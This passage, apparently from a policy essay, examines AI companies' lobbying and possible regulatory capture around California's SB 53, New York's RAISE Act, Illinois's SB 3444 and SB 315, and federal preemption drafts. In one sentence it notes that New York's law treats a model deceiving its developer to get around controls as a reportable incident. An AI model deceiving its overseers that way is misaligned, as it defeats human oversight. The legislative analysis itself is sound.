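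### OpenAI's subpoenas

While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised the company. One was Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena for documents, including Encode's private communications about SB 53. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a watchdog group on the committee's list of the bill's supporters, and several other nonprofits.

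The subpoenas came from OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to block the company's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with its critics. Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

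Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk's money. Musk, a competitor, was suing OpenAI, so the company had reason to find out whether supposedly independent groups were working for him. Such a link would have mattered to lawmakers too. Kwon's explanation does less to justify demanding Encode's communications about a California safety bill, which had no obvious bearing on OpenAI's corporate structure. Calvin regarded the demand as intimidation. Even if OpenAI didn't intend it that way, a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena and may hesitate to oppose the company again.

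If OpenAI used the lawsuit to discourage supporters of a bill, that would be corrosive capture by an unusual method. The subpoenas show only that it asked for the documents. Internal messages about why its lawyers included SB 53 in the requests could show whether that was the aim. Encode continued to support the bill, and it passed.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known capture accusation against a single AI company came two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work,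 described his fear of AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He slightly overstated the exemption, since a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to report incidents and publish basic information. However, such a company is not typical of the startups Sacks was defending.

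The history of SB 53 gives Sacks little support. Anthropic declined to endorse SB 1047, the stricter bill Wiener had written the year before, and the changes it requested would have freed small developers from duties. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic announced its support eight months after Wiener introduced it. Sacks could answer that Anthropic influences state laws indirectly, by persuading the public and advocacy groups that AI is dangerous. A bill's text can't rule out that kind of agenda-setting, but it wouldn't explain how startups are harmed by a law that applies to almost none of them.

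As with SB 1047, Anthropic may have gained something over its large competitors. It wrote in its letter that the law would create "a level playing field", and that without one, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If so, preventing rivals from dropping their safety programmes helps both the public and any company that wants to keep its own. But rivals like Meta and xAI can easily afford to write a safety plan, so the law cannot have been much of a barrier to competition.

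### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will change it the following year. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. On 11 December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul's draft replaced the text of the RAISE Act with nearly the same words as SB 53. Legislators then won back some of their own provisions. Hochul signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

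The table compares the June text of New York's act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with California's law and with the final New York version (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

| Subject | RAISE Act, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as California |
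| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | Required before release | Must describe how the developer "approaches" risks | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries | Published summaries |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
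| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to expand the rules | None | Recommendations to the legislature | A new state office may add reporting requirements |
| In force | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The greatest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. It covered a developer's internal use of a model as well as sales to customers, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce it, including by keeping a product off the market in New York. Under the June text, a developer was responsible for harm from someone else's misuse of its model only if the developer's own conduct was a substantial factor and it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm. The final law requires a developer to describe how it weighs the risks before releasing a model, but allows it to release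 the model whatever it finds.

The sponsors counted the 72-hour deadline as a victory, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists it first among the provisions they recovered. The deadline is much shorter than California's, and it starts when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. But the final text also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, so the deadline applies to far fewer events than it would have in June. The June version would have required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, the failure of a major safety control or the unauthorised use of a model, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final text, most incidents count only after someone has died or been injured, or after a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The exception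 is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Some parts of the final law are stricter than the June bill. A large developer must report regularly on the risks of its internal models and pay a share of the new office's costs. It also has to file a statement naming its main owners before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This may sound like the licence that Altman proposed in 2023, but the office does not have to approve anything, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The office's power to demand more information is probably worth more, because it lets New York respond to new risks without passing another law. (The California committee also credited the RAISE Act with whistleblower protections. They appear in neither the June text nor the final one, so the committee seems to have been describing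 an earlier draft.)

Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point about phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk", because a developer could have been penalized for misinterpreting them. But her explanation does not cover the fines, since a maximum of $30 million is specific. She reportedly wanted a flat limit of $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

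The June bill's test of who had to comply was also specific. It counted what a company had spent on computing, while the final law counts revenue. The final law mostly leaves out firms that have raised billions from investors but sell little, which the June bill would have covered. City & State notes that the spending test would also have reached Chinese developers, which tend to have less revenue. As in California, the change helped well-funded newcomers more than incumbents.

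### Who lobbied Hochul

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, sent legislators a memo against the RAISE Act in June, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) described Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator as backers of a "lobbying blitz" to get Hochul to veto the bill. The network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms, according to state records cited in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade associations, also asked for a veto.

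The largest companies were less visible. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills such as the RAISE Act, but not what they asked for. Both companies belong to Tech:NYC, a local industry group whose members also include Amazon and Microsoft. According to The American Prospect, a Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times that the group wanted the bill to look more like California's law.

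Hochul's first draft did that. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cites sources who said that her changes went beyond what Tech:NYC had been seeking, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. The two reports are compatible if Tech:NYC wanted the laws brought closer together but not made identical. If the sources are right, the group's lobbying cannot explain the whole rewrite. Hochul may have been listening to opponents with larger demands, such as the investors. She may also have thought that a second state should not make companies follow different rules. One of Transformer's sources saw little difference between signing her version and vetoing the bill, since the same companies already had to obey the same rules in California.

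Both sides raised money for Hochul. The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had held fundraisers for her, and that the bill's supporters had held one too. The super PAC Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated to her reelection campaign and attacked Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article from The Verge, describes an advertising campaign against the bill that reached more than two million people and was run by a group of technology companies and universities. More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged.

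Industry groups asked for a text closer to California's and Hochul proposed one, but the evidence doesn't prove that a donation or an advertisement changed a clause. The investors who wanted a veto didn't get one, though the law did exclude companies with little revenue. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, described the industry as trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us" and said that legislators had fought back. The final text partly supports his account, because legislators changed Hochul's draft even though she had initially treated it as her best offer.

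### Existing practice or a weaker text

Anthropic's view of the RAISE Act changed between June and December. After the legislature passed the bill, Jack Clark wrote on X that Anthropic had not taken a position on it, but he criticised parts of it. He thought its key definitions were too broad, and its 72-hour reporting deadline so short that developers would report trivial events and be distracted from serious ones. He also complained that a company might have no chance to correct a deficient plan, and that fines of millions of dollars for technical violations could threaten smaller companies.

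That last criticism was weak. The June bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, so an ordinary startup would have faced no fines under it. His complaint about definitions was stronger, because "unauthorised use" of a popular model could be very common, even though the bill also required evidence of increased danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded positively when the RAISE Act was signed in December. OpenAI's Lehane called "the combination of the Empire State with the Golden State" a big step, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that took the remark from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, told The New York Times that the two states' laws should inspire Congress to build on them.

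The companies may have backed the laws because they already did most of what the laws require, or only because lawmakers had weakened the text. The first explanation reflects well on the companies if they were responsible and wanted others to meet their standard, but less well if the laws changed nothing. If the second is right, they gave their support in return for weaker laws, which would be corrosive capture.

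There is good evidence that the laws largely formalise what major developers were already doing. Anthropic told California's legislature that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many others already followed. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes one of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, calling the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Supporters had a reason to play down the burden, but New York's legislature similarly found in S. 8828 that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them disclosed enough. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, less than three months after Newsom signed the law.

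However, the framework clauses can't show which explanation is right, because both the strict and the weak texts contained some version of them. If existing practice were the only explanation, a company that already had a safety plan would have had little reason to wait for the amendments. The evidence has to come from the clauses that required more than companies were already doing, and from whether lawmakers later removed or kept them.

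A clause removed from the June RAISE Act would have let a court overrule a developer's decision to release a model, and one removed from SB 53 would have required an outsider to check whether a developer kept its promises. A company can publish a safety plan for years without accepting either. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 within days of the audit clause's removal, and it praised the RAISE Act only after the release ban and the larger fines had gone. This timing favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it. Clark's published objections to the RAISE Act were to its definitions, deadline and fines, and Anthropic's letter on SB 53 does not mention audits. The company may have been willing to accept them, or it may have needed several months to decide.

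Anthropic's support did not, however, depend on getting everything it asked for. It had asked California in 2024 to extend the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to 15 days, and Clark objected to the same deadline again in June 2025. Anthropic still supported New York's law, which kept the deadline. Neither state gave companies the right to correct a violation before paying a fine, which Clark and the California trade associations had both wanted. Accepting the deadline was a smaller concession than it looks, though, because a narrower definition of an incident had left Anthropic with less to fear from it.

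For OpenAI and Meta, the second explanation is more convincing. OpenAI had a safety framework well before SB 53, but it didn't endorse the bill and asked Newsom to accept other commitments in place of the state's rules. Meta spoke up after the legislature had voted. If either company had supported these laws because they matched its existing practice, it could have said so before the votes, as Anthropic did.

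The two explanations are also partly compatible, because the amendments moved both laws towards existing practice. The amendments kept the published plans and model reports but removed the audits, the release ban and the larger fines. The large developers still gave something up compared with having no law, since they can now be fined for breaking promises that used to be voluntary. But they escaped nearly everything in the original bills that would have let someone else judge whether those promises were good enough. Their response to a bill that requires audits is a better test of their motives, and Illinois took up such a bill in 2026.

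## Illinois in 2026: a liability shield and an audit law

In spring 2026 the Illinois legislature considered two bills about catastrophic AI risk. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe if they published safety documents. SB 315 required the largest developers to pay for an outside audit every year. OpenAI and Anthropic each took positions on both bills, so one can compare how each company treated a rule that would protect it and one that would cost it money.

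### What SB 3444 offered

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on 4 February. It covered anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power. These developers would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

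To qualify for the liability shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments at release. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds and security, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. The developer had to say "whether and how" it would use outside evaluators, so it could have said it would use none. It could redact trade secrets, and no state agency would have reviewed the rest.

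A new model needed neither document if the developer foresaw no material difference in risk from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for protection from lawsuits by agreeing to follow the EU's Code of Practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI had signed the Code, and had asked California for much the same concession in its August 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. The California concession would have replaced state duties, whereas the Illinois one would have protected the developer from lawsuits. The resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the clause, but correspondence with Cunningham's office might show whether it did.

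SB 3444 didn't oblige anyone to publish anything. A developer that ignored it lost only the shield, and the bill contained no fines.

### What a shield takes away

If someone used an AI model to make a pathogen that killed 200 people, a victim's family could sue the developer for negligence unless a liability shield applied. The family would have to show that the developer owed them reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, perhaps by testing too little, and that this failure helped cause the death. They might well lose, because the developer would blame the killer and courts have settled little about how liability law applies to AI. But the developer could also lose, and that risk gives it a reason to be careful.

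Under SB 3444, the developer could have cited its protocol and report in its defense. If it had followed the protocol, the family would have had to prove that it acted intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. If the protocol promised two days of testing and the developer did two days, it would not have mattered that a careful company would have spent two months. Read literally, the bill required the developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that later neglected its monitoring plan might still have been protected from liability.

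The victims, their insurers and the public would then have borne the loss, since the killer could rarely pay. The family could still have sued a business that had built a product on the model, because the shield covered only developers that had trained a frontier model themselves. SB 3444 could therefore have shifted a developer's liability onto its customers even without a contract, whereas SB 1047 would have voided contracts that did so.

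A shield also changes which precautions are worth paying for. For example, a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $2 million a year to whoever would have to pay for the disaster. A developer that expected to pay would spend up to that amount, while a shielded developer would have only its reputation to protect. The documents themselves would have cost the large developers little, since they already published similar ones, and the safety law would have been a net benefit to them.

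The threshold in SB 3444 would also have excluded small firms from the liability shield, whereas the one in SB 53 spares them a burden. A small company whose cheaper model contributed to the same disaster would have remained liable for negligence. A large developer would also have remained liable if its model injured 99 people instead of 100.

### The case for a shield

Supporters of liability shields argue that companies cannot plan around a standard that a jury will set after a disaster. They say a single judgment could bankrupt a developer and insurers may refuse to cover the risk, so companies may hold back useful models. In their view, if the legislature states in advance which precautions are enough, developers know what to do and have a reason to do it. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in an article reproduced on the California State Senate's *In The News* page, called a federal liability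 standard the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to agree on. Such a standard would shield developers from most liability in return for other terms.

This can be a fair exchange if someone checks the precautions and victims still receive compensation. In 1986 Congress limited lawsuits against childhood vaccine makers, but a federal agency must approve each vaccine, and a tax on every dose finances a fund that compensates people who are injured. SB 3444 had no approval process or compensation fund.

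The bill's critics objected that publishing documents verifies nothing. PPC Land reported a lawyer's complaint that the bill reduced liability to compliance rituals. Because the shield depended on the developer having followed its protocol, a court would have checked that, but only after a disaster and only against the developer's own promises. Anthropic's 2024 proposal for SB 1047 had instead used the same kind of document to hold a developer liable if its plan was poor. A shield that depended on outside testing, which the voluntary review panels in California's SB 813 might provide, would have been easier to defend.

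### The audits in SB 315

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first version of SB 315 on 11 May. Most of it follows the California and New York laws, including their thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The audit requirement is new. The text that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

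The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor checks whether the developer has kept its own promises, not whether those promises are good enough. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), saying a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. Part of the objection to SB 3444 therefore applies to SB 315 too, but SB 315 requires an outside audit every year, before anything has gone wrong.

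SB 315 also preserves existing legal rights. Victims cannot sue over a breach of the Act, but they can still sue for negligence, and an unfavorable audit report might help their case.

The Senate changed the audit rules within ten days, as a comparison with the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) shows.

| Subject | First version, 11 May | Senate text, 21 May |
|---|---|---|
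| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor | "Independent", with no details | No financial interest in the developer; pay cannot depend on the result |
| State's access to the report | Complete, except where federal law requires redactions | Developer may also redact trade secrets and security information |
| Federal rules that can replace Illinois's | Must have equivalent incident reporting; replace only the reporting duties | Must also require equivalent audits; can replace the whole Act |

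Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, attributed the amendments to recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, without saying who wanted what. The independence rules were probably a response to the Republican leader, John Curran, who had complained that nothing in the bill stopped his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The delay and the extra redactions helped the large developers, but they fit corrosive capture only weakly because there were good reasons for both. Auditors need time to prepare, and a report on a company's security could help an attacker. The last change made the bill stricter in one respect, because a federal law without audits could no longer take its place.

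### Who took which side

Illinois committees accept witness slips, short forms people use to record support for or opposition to a bill. The positions below come instead from testimony and statements, which also include reasons.

| Who | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported in April; disowned its blanket support in May | Testified in support |
| Anthropic | Opposed unless changed | Testified in support; requested amendments |
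| TechNet | – | Objected to the audits |
| American Innovators Network | – | Objected to the audits |
| NetChoice | – | Opposed; asked for the audits' removal |

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 became widely known in April through reports such as Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). In a statement to CBS News for *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI said it wanted a consistent safety framework with penalties like those in California and New York, although SB 3444 had no such penalties. OpenAI did not mention the bill's liability shield in the statement.

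Anthropic told CBS News that SB 3444 was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since the shield did not cover reckless developers or smaller disasters. The company offered to work with Cunningham on changes, and it testified for a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required independent audits of developers' safety and child-protection plans. According to Fortune (2026), SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass.

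The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee the next day. No committee had voted on the bill, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026). The House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 on 27 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

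OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 before it passed, whereas OpenAI praised the California and New York laws only after they were signed. OpenAI argues that until Congress acts, states should pass laws that mirror one another, creating a national standard step by step. That explains its support for most of SB 315 but not for the annual audits, which neither California nor New York required. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the coalition that includes Andreessen Horowitz, complained about this departure from the common framework.

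Kudon also called the audits an expensive requirement for startups with few or no lawyers, but a startup has to hire an auditor only if it has trained a frontier model and earns more than $500 million a year. His argument that fast-growing companies may soon pass that figure is better.

The trade association NetChoice made the most detailed case against the audits. Its testimony, Bos (2026), *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, argued that the bill required audits to "generally accepted" standards when frontier safety had no such standards and no recognised auditors. This is a real problem, and the extra year may not be enough to solve it. But the testimony also attacked a ban on unreasonable catastrophic risk and a child-safety clause, neither of which was in the text the Senate had passed five days earlier. Its complaint about children's emotional distress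 was more relevant to SB 3261.

NetChoice noted that its views were not necessarily those of its members, so its testimony doesn't show where Google or Meta stood. Neither Schweikert nor Dougherty reported a position from either company. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described the technology lobby against SB 315 as fierce but said that Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of it.

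### The same companies on both bills

OpenAI backed the liability shield, as the corrosive charge predicts, but it did not publicly resist the audit requirement, which would cost it money. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that Lehane called the blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight. That is hard to accept in full, because the bill is only six pages long and its official summary describes the shield straight after the Act's name. Still, OpenAI's statement to CBS News described a bill with penalties, so the company may have paid more attention to the clauses recognising the EU and federal frameworks than to the rest. Internal emails from before April could show whether it wanted the shield.

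By May, OpenAI also had little to lose by dropping SB 3444, which had stalled and brought the company bad publicity. Its support for SB 315 is more meaningful, because that bill was about to become law. But the auditors check OpenAI against a framework that OpenAI writes, which makes the audit one of the easier kinds of outside scrutiny to accept.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 even though the bill would have protected it as much as OpenAI, which is the reverse of what the corrosive charge predicts. It also supported mandatory audits in SB 3261 before SB 315 had a text, which suggests that the audit clause had not kept it from endorsing California's SB 53 earlier. Self-interest could also explain Anthropic's positions. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals gains less from a shield than they do, and a reputation for safety helps it win customers. Opposing SB 3444 also risked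 little, because experts expected the bill to fail. But none of this fits entry-barrier capture, because SB 315 exempts small firms from the audits and Anthropic has to pay for its own.

A later Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The evaluators would have to judge how dangerous the models are, which an Illinois auditor need not do. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with other large technology companies over the proposal. If OpenAI is resisting it, its acceptance of outside scrutiny in Illinois did not extend to letting an outsider decide whether its models are safe.

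## The federal drive to override state AI laws

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier developers. Since 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration had been trying to override such laws through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Their proposals ranged from a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them to a bill stricter than any of the three state laws.

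A company's position on federal preemption is more direct evidence of its motives than its position on a single state bill. A company that opposes a state bill can say it wants a national rule instead, as OpenAI said of SB 1047, but a federal proposal either contains such a rule or doesn't. A company that wants one binding standard should support a federal law that replaces the state duties with similar ones, and oppose a ban on state laws with no federal replacement. If it mainly wants to escape regulation, as the corrosive charge has it, such a ban is the best outcome. A company that wants a barrier against smaller rivals should also ask for federal duties, but ones that cover more small firms than the three states' laws, which exempt nearly all of them.

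Most of the proposals would have set a ceiling, barring states from going beyond the federal rule. A federal floor would let states keep stricter laws. A company can reasonably oppose a floor because it would still face different rules in different states, so opposing a floor is weaker evidence of corrosive capture than supporting a ban on state laws that imposes no federal duty.

| Measure | Effect on state laws | Federal duty in their place |
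|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, struck out July 2025 | No state AI laws for ten years | None |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits; loss of some broadband money | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asked Congress to override them | A "minimally burdensome" standard, for Congress to write |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Three-year bar on laws about developing models | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports |
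| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar on developer duties in three areas, with no end date | Similar duties, plus minimum standards and emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, outline of November 2026 | Stricter state laws survive | The July duties, with additions |

### Overrides with nothing in their place

The ten-year moratorium was part of a large budget bill in 2025. It came with no federal safety duties, so frontier developers would have had no state or federal AI safety law to obey. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By the end, few senators would defend a moratorium without federal safety duties, but the margin doesn't show how they would vote on a federal law that included them.

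President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband subsidy programme. The order relied on lawsuits and money because a president cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law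 either.

Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risk. The Justice Department and xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". A frontier developer sued over a state law and the state then weakened it, as one would expect if the corrosive charge were true. But the order of events doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the rewrite, or that xAI's suit mattered more than the government's. xAI also doesn't oppose every state law, since Elon Musk had endorsed the much stricter SB 1047.

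In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Amazon, Google and Meta, welcomed it. Its president, Matt Schruers, said that the framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" might end in court. CCIA thus supported overriding state laws and argued for a light federal rule to replace them.

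### Two fights in state capitals

The administration also opposed state bills before they became law. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. The bill resembled California's SB 53 and had the same computing and revenue thresholds. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children were likely to use, a child protection plan. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

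On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "an unfixable bill". The tech news site The Next Web reported the letter, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes what followed. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its sponsor, Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, despite the White House's opposition to his bill.

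The letter probably helped to kill the bill, but it is harder to say whether that was capture. The bill exempted startups from its main duties, so the administration could not have been protecting them from those. The big developers did gain, because they avoided another set of reports. But Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring industry influence, and the letter came from the White House, which already had a policy of challenging state AI laws. Messages between AI companies and the office that sent the letter could show whether any company asked for it.

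In Connecticut, the industry group CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026. On 7 May its state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto because the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill. No amendment could have answered CCIA's complaint, as was also the case with OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047.

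### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal duties. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, and breaking the bill's safety rules would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also describes provisions on incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the leading laboratories would have faced audits twice a year.

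In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy models. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. But the draft's preemption reached well beyond catastrophic risk. It would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks in AI-generated content.

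Few people outside Congress were satisfied with the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. His group had already run advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. They expected the technology industry to "weaponize" the clause in court, since companies could argue that many state rules on the use of AI also regulate its development.

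In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

Industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Because the draft would have delivered some uniformity, their opposition counts against the view that the industry only wants uniform rules, but how much depends on what each group disliked. A group that thinks three years of uniformity is too short could still want a national standard, whereas a group that objects to the audits is closer to wanting no standard.

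### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its duties are stronger than those in any of the three state laws. California, New York and Illinois let developers decide how strict their safety frameworks will be. The federal bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Developers would also have to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one was hurt, a duty that California removed from SB 53 before passing it.

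Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Very large ones would also have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

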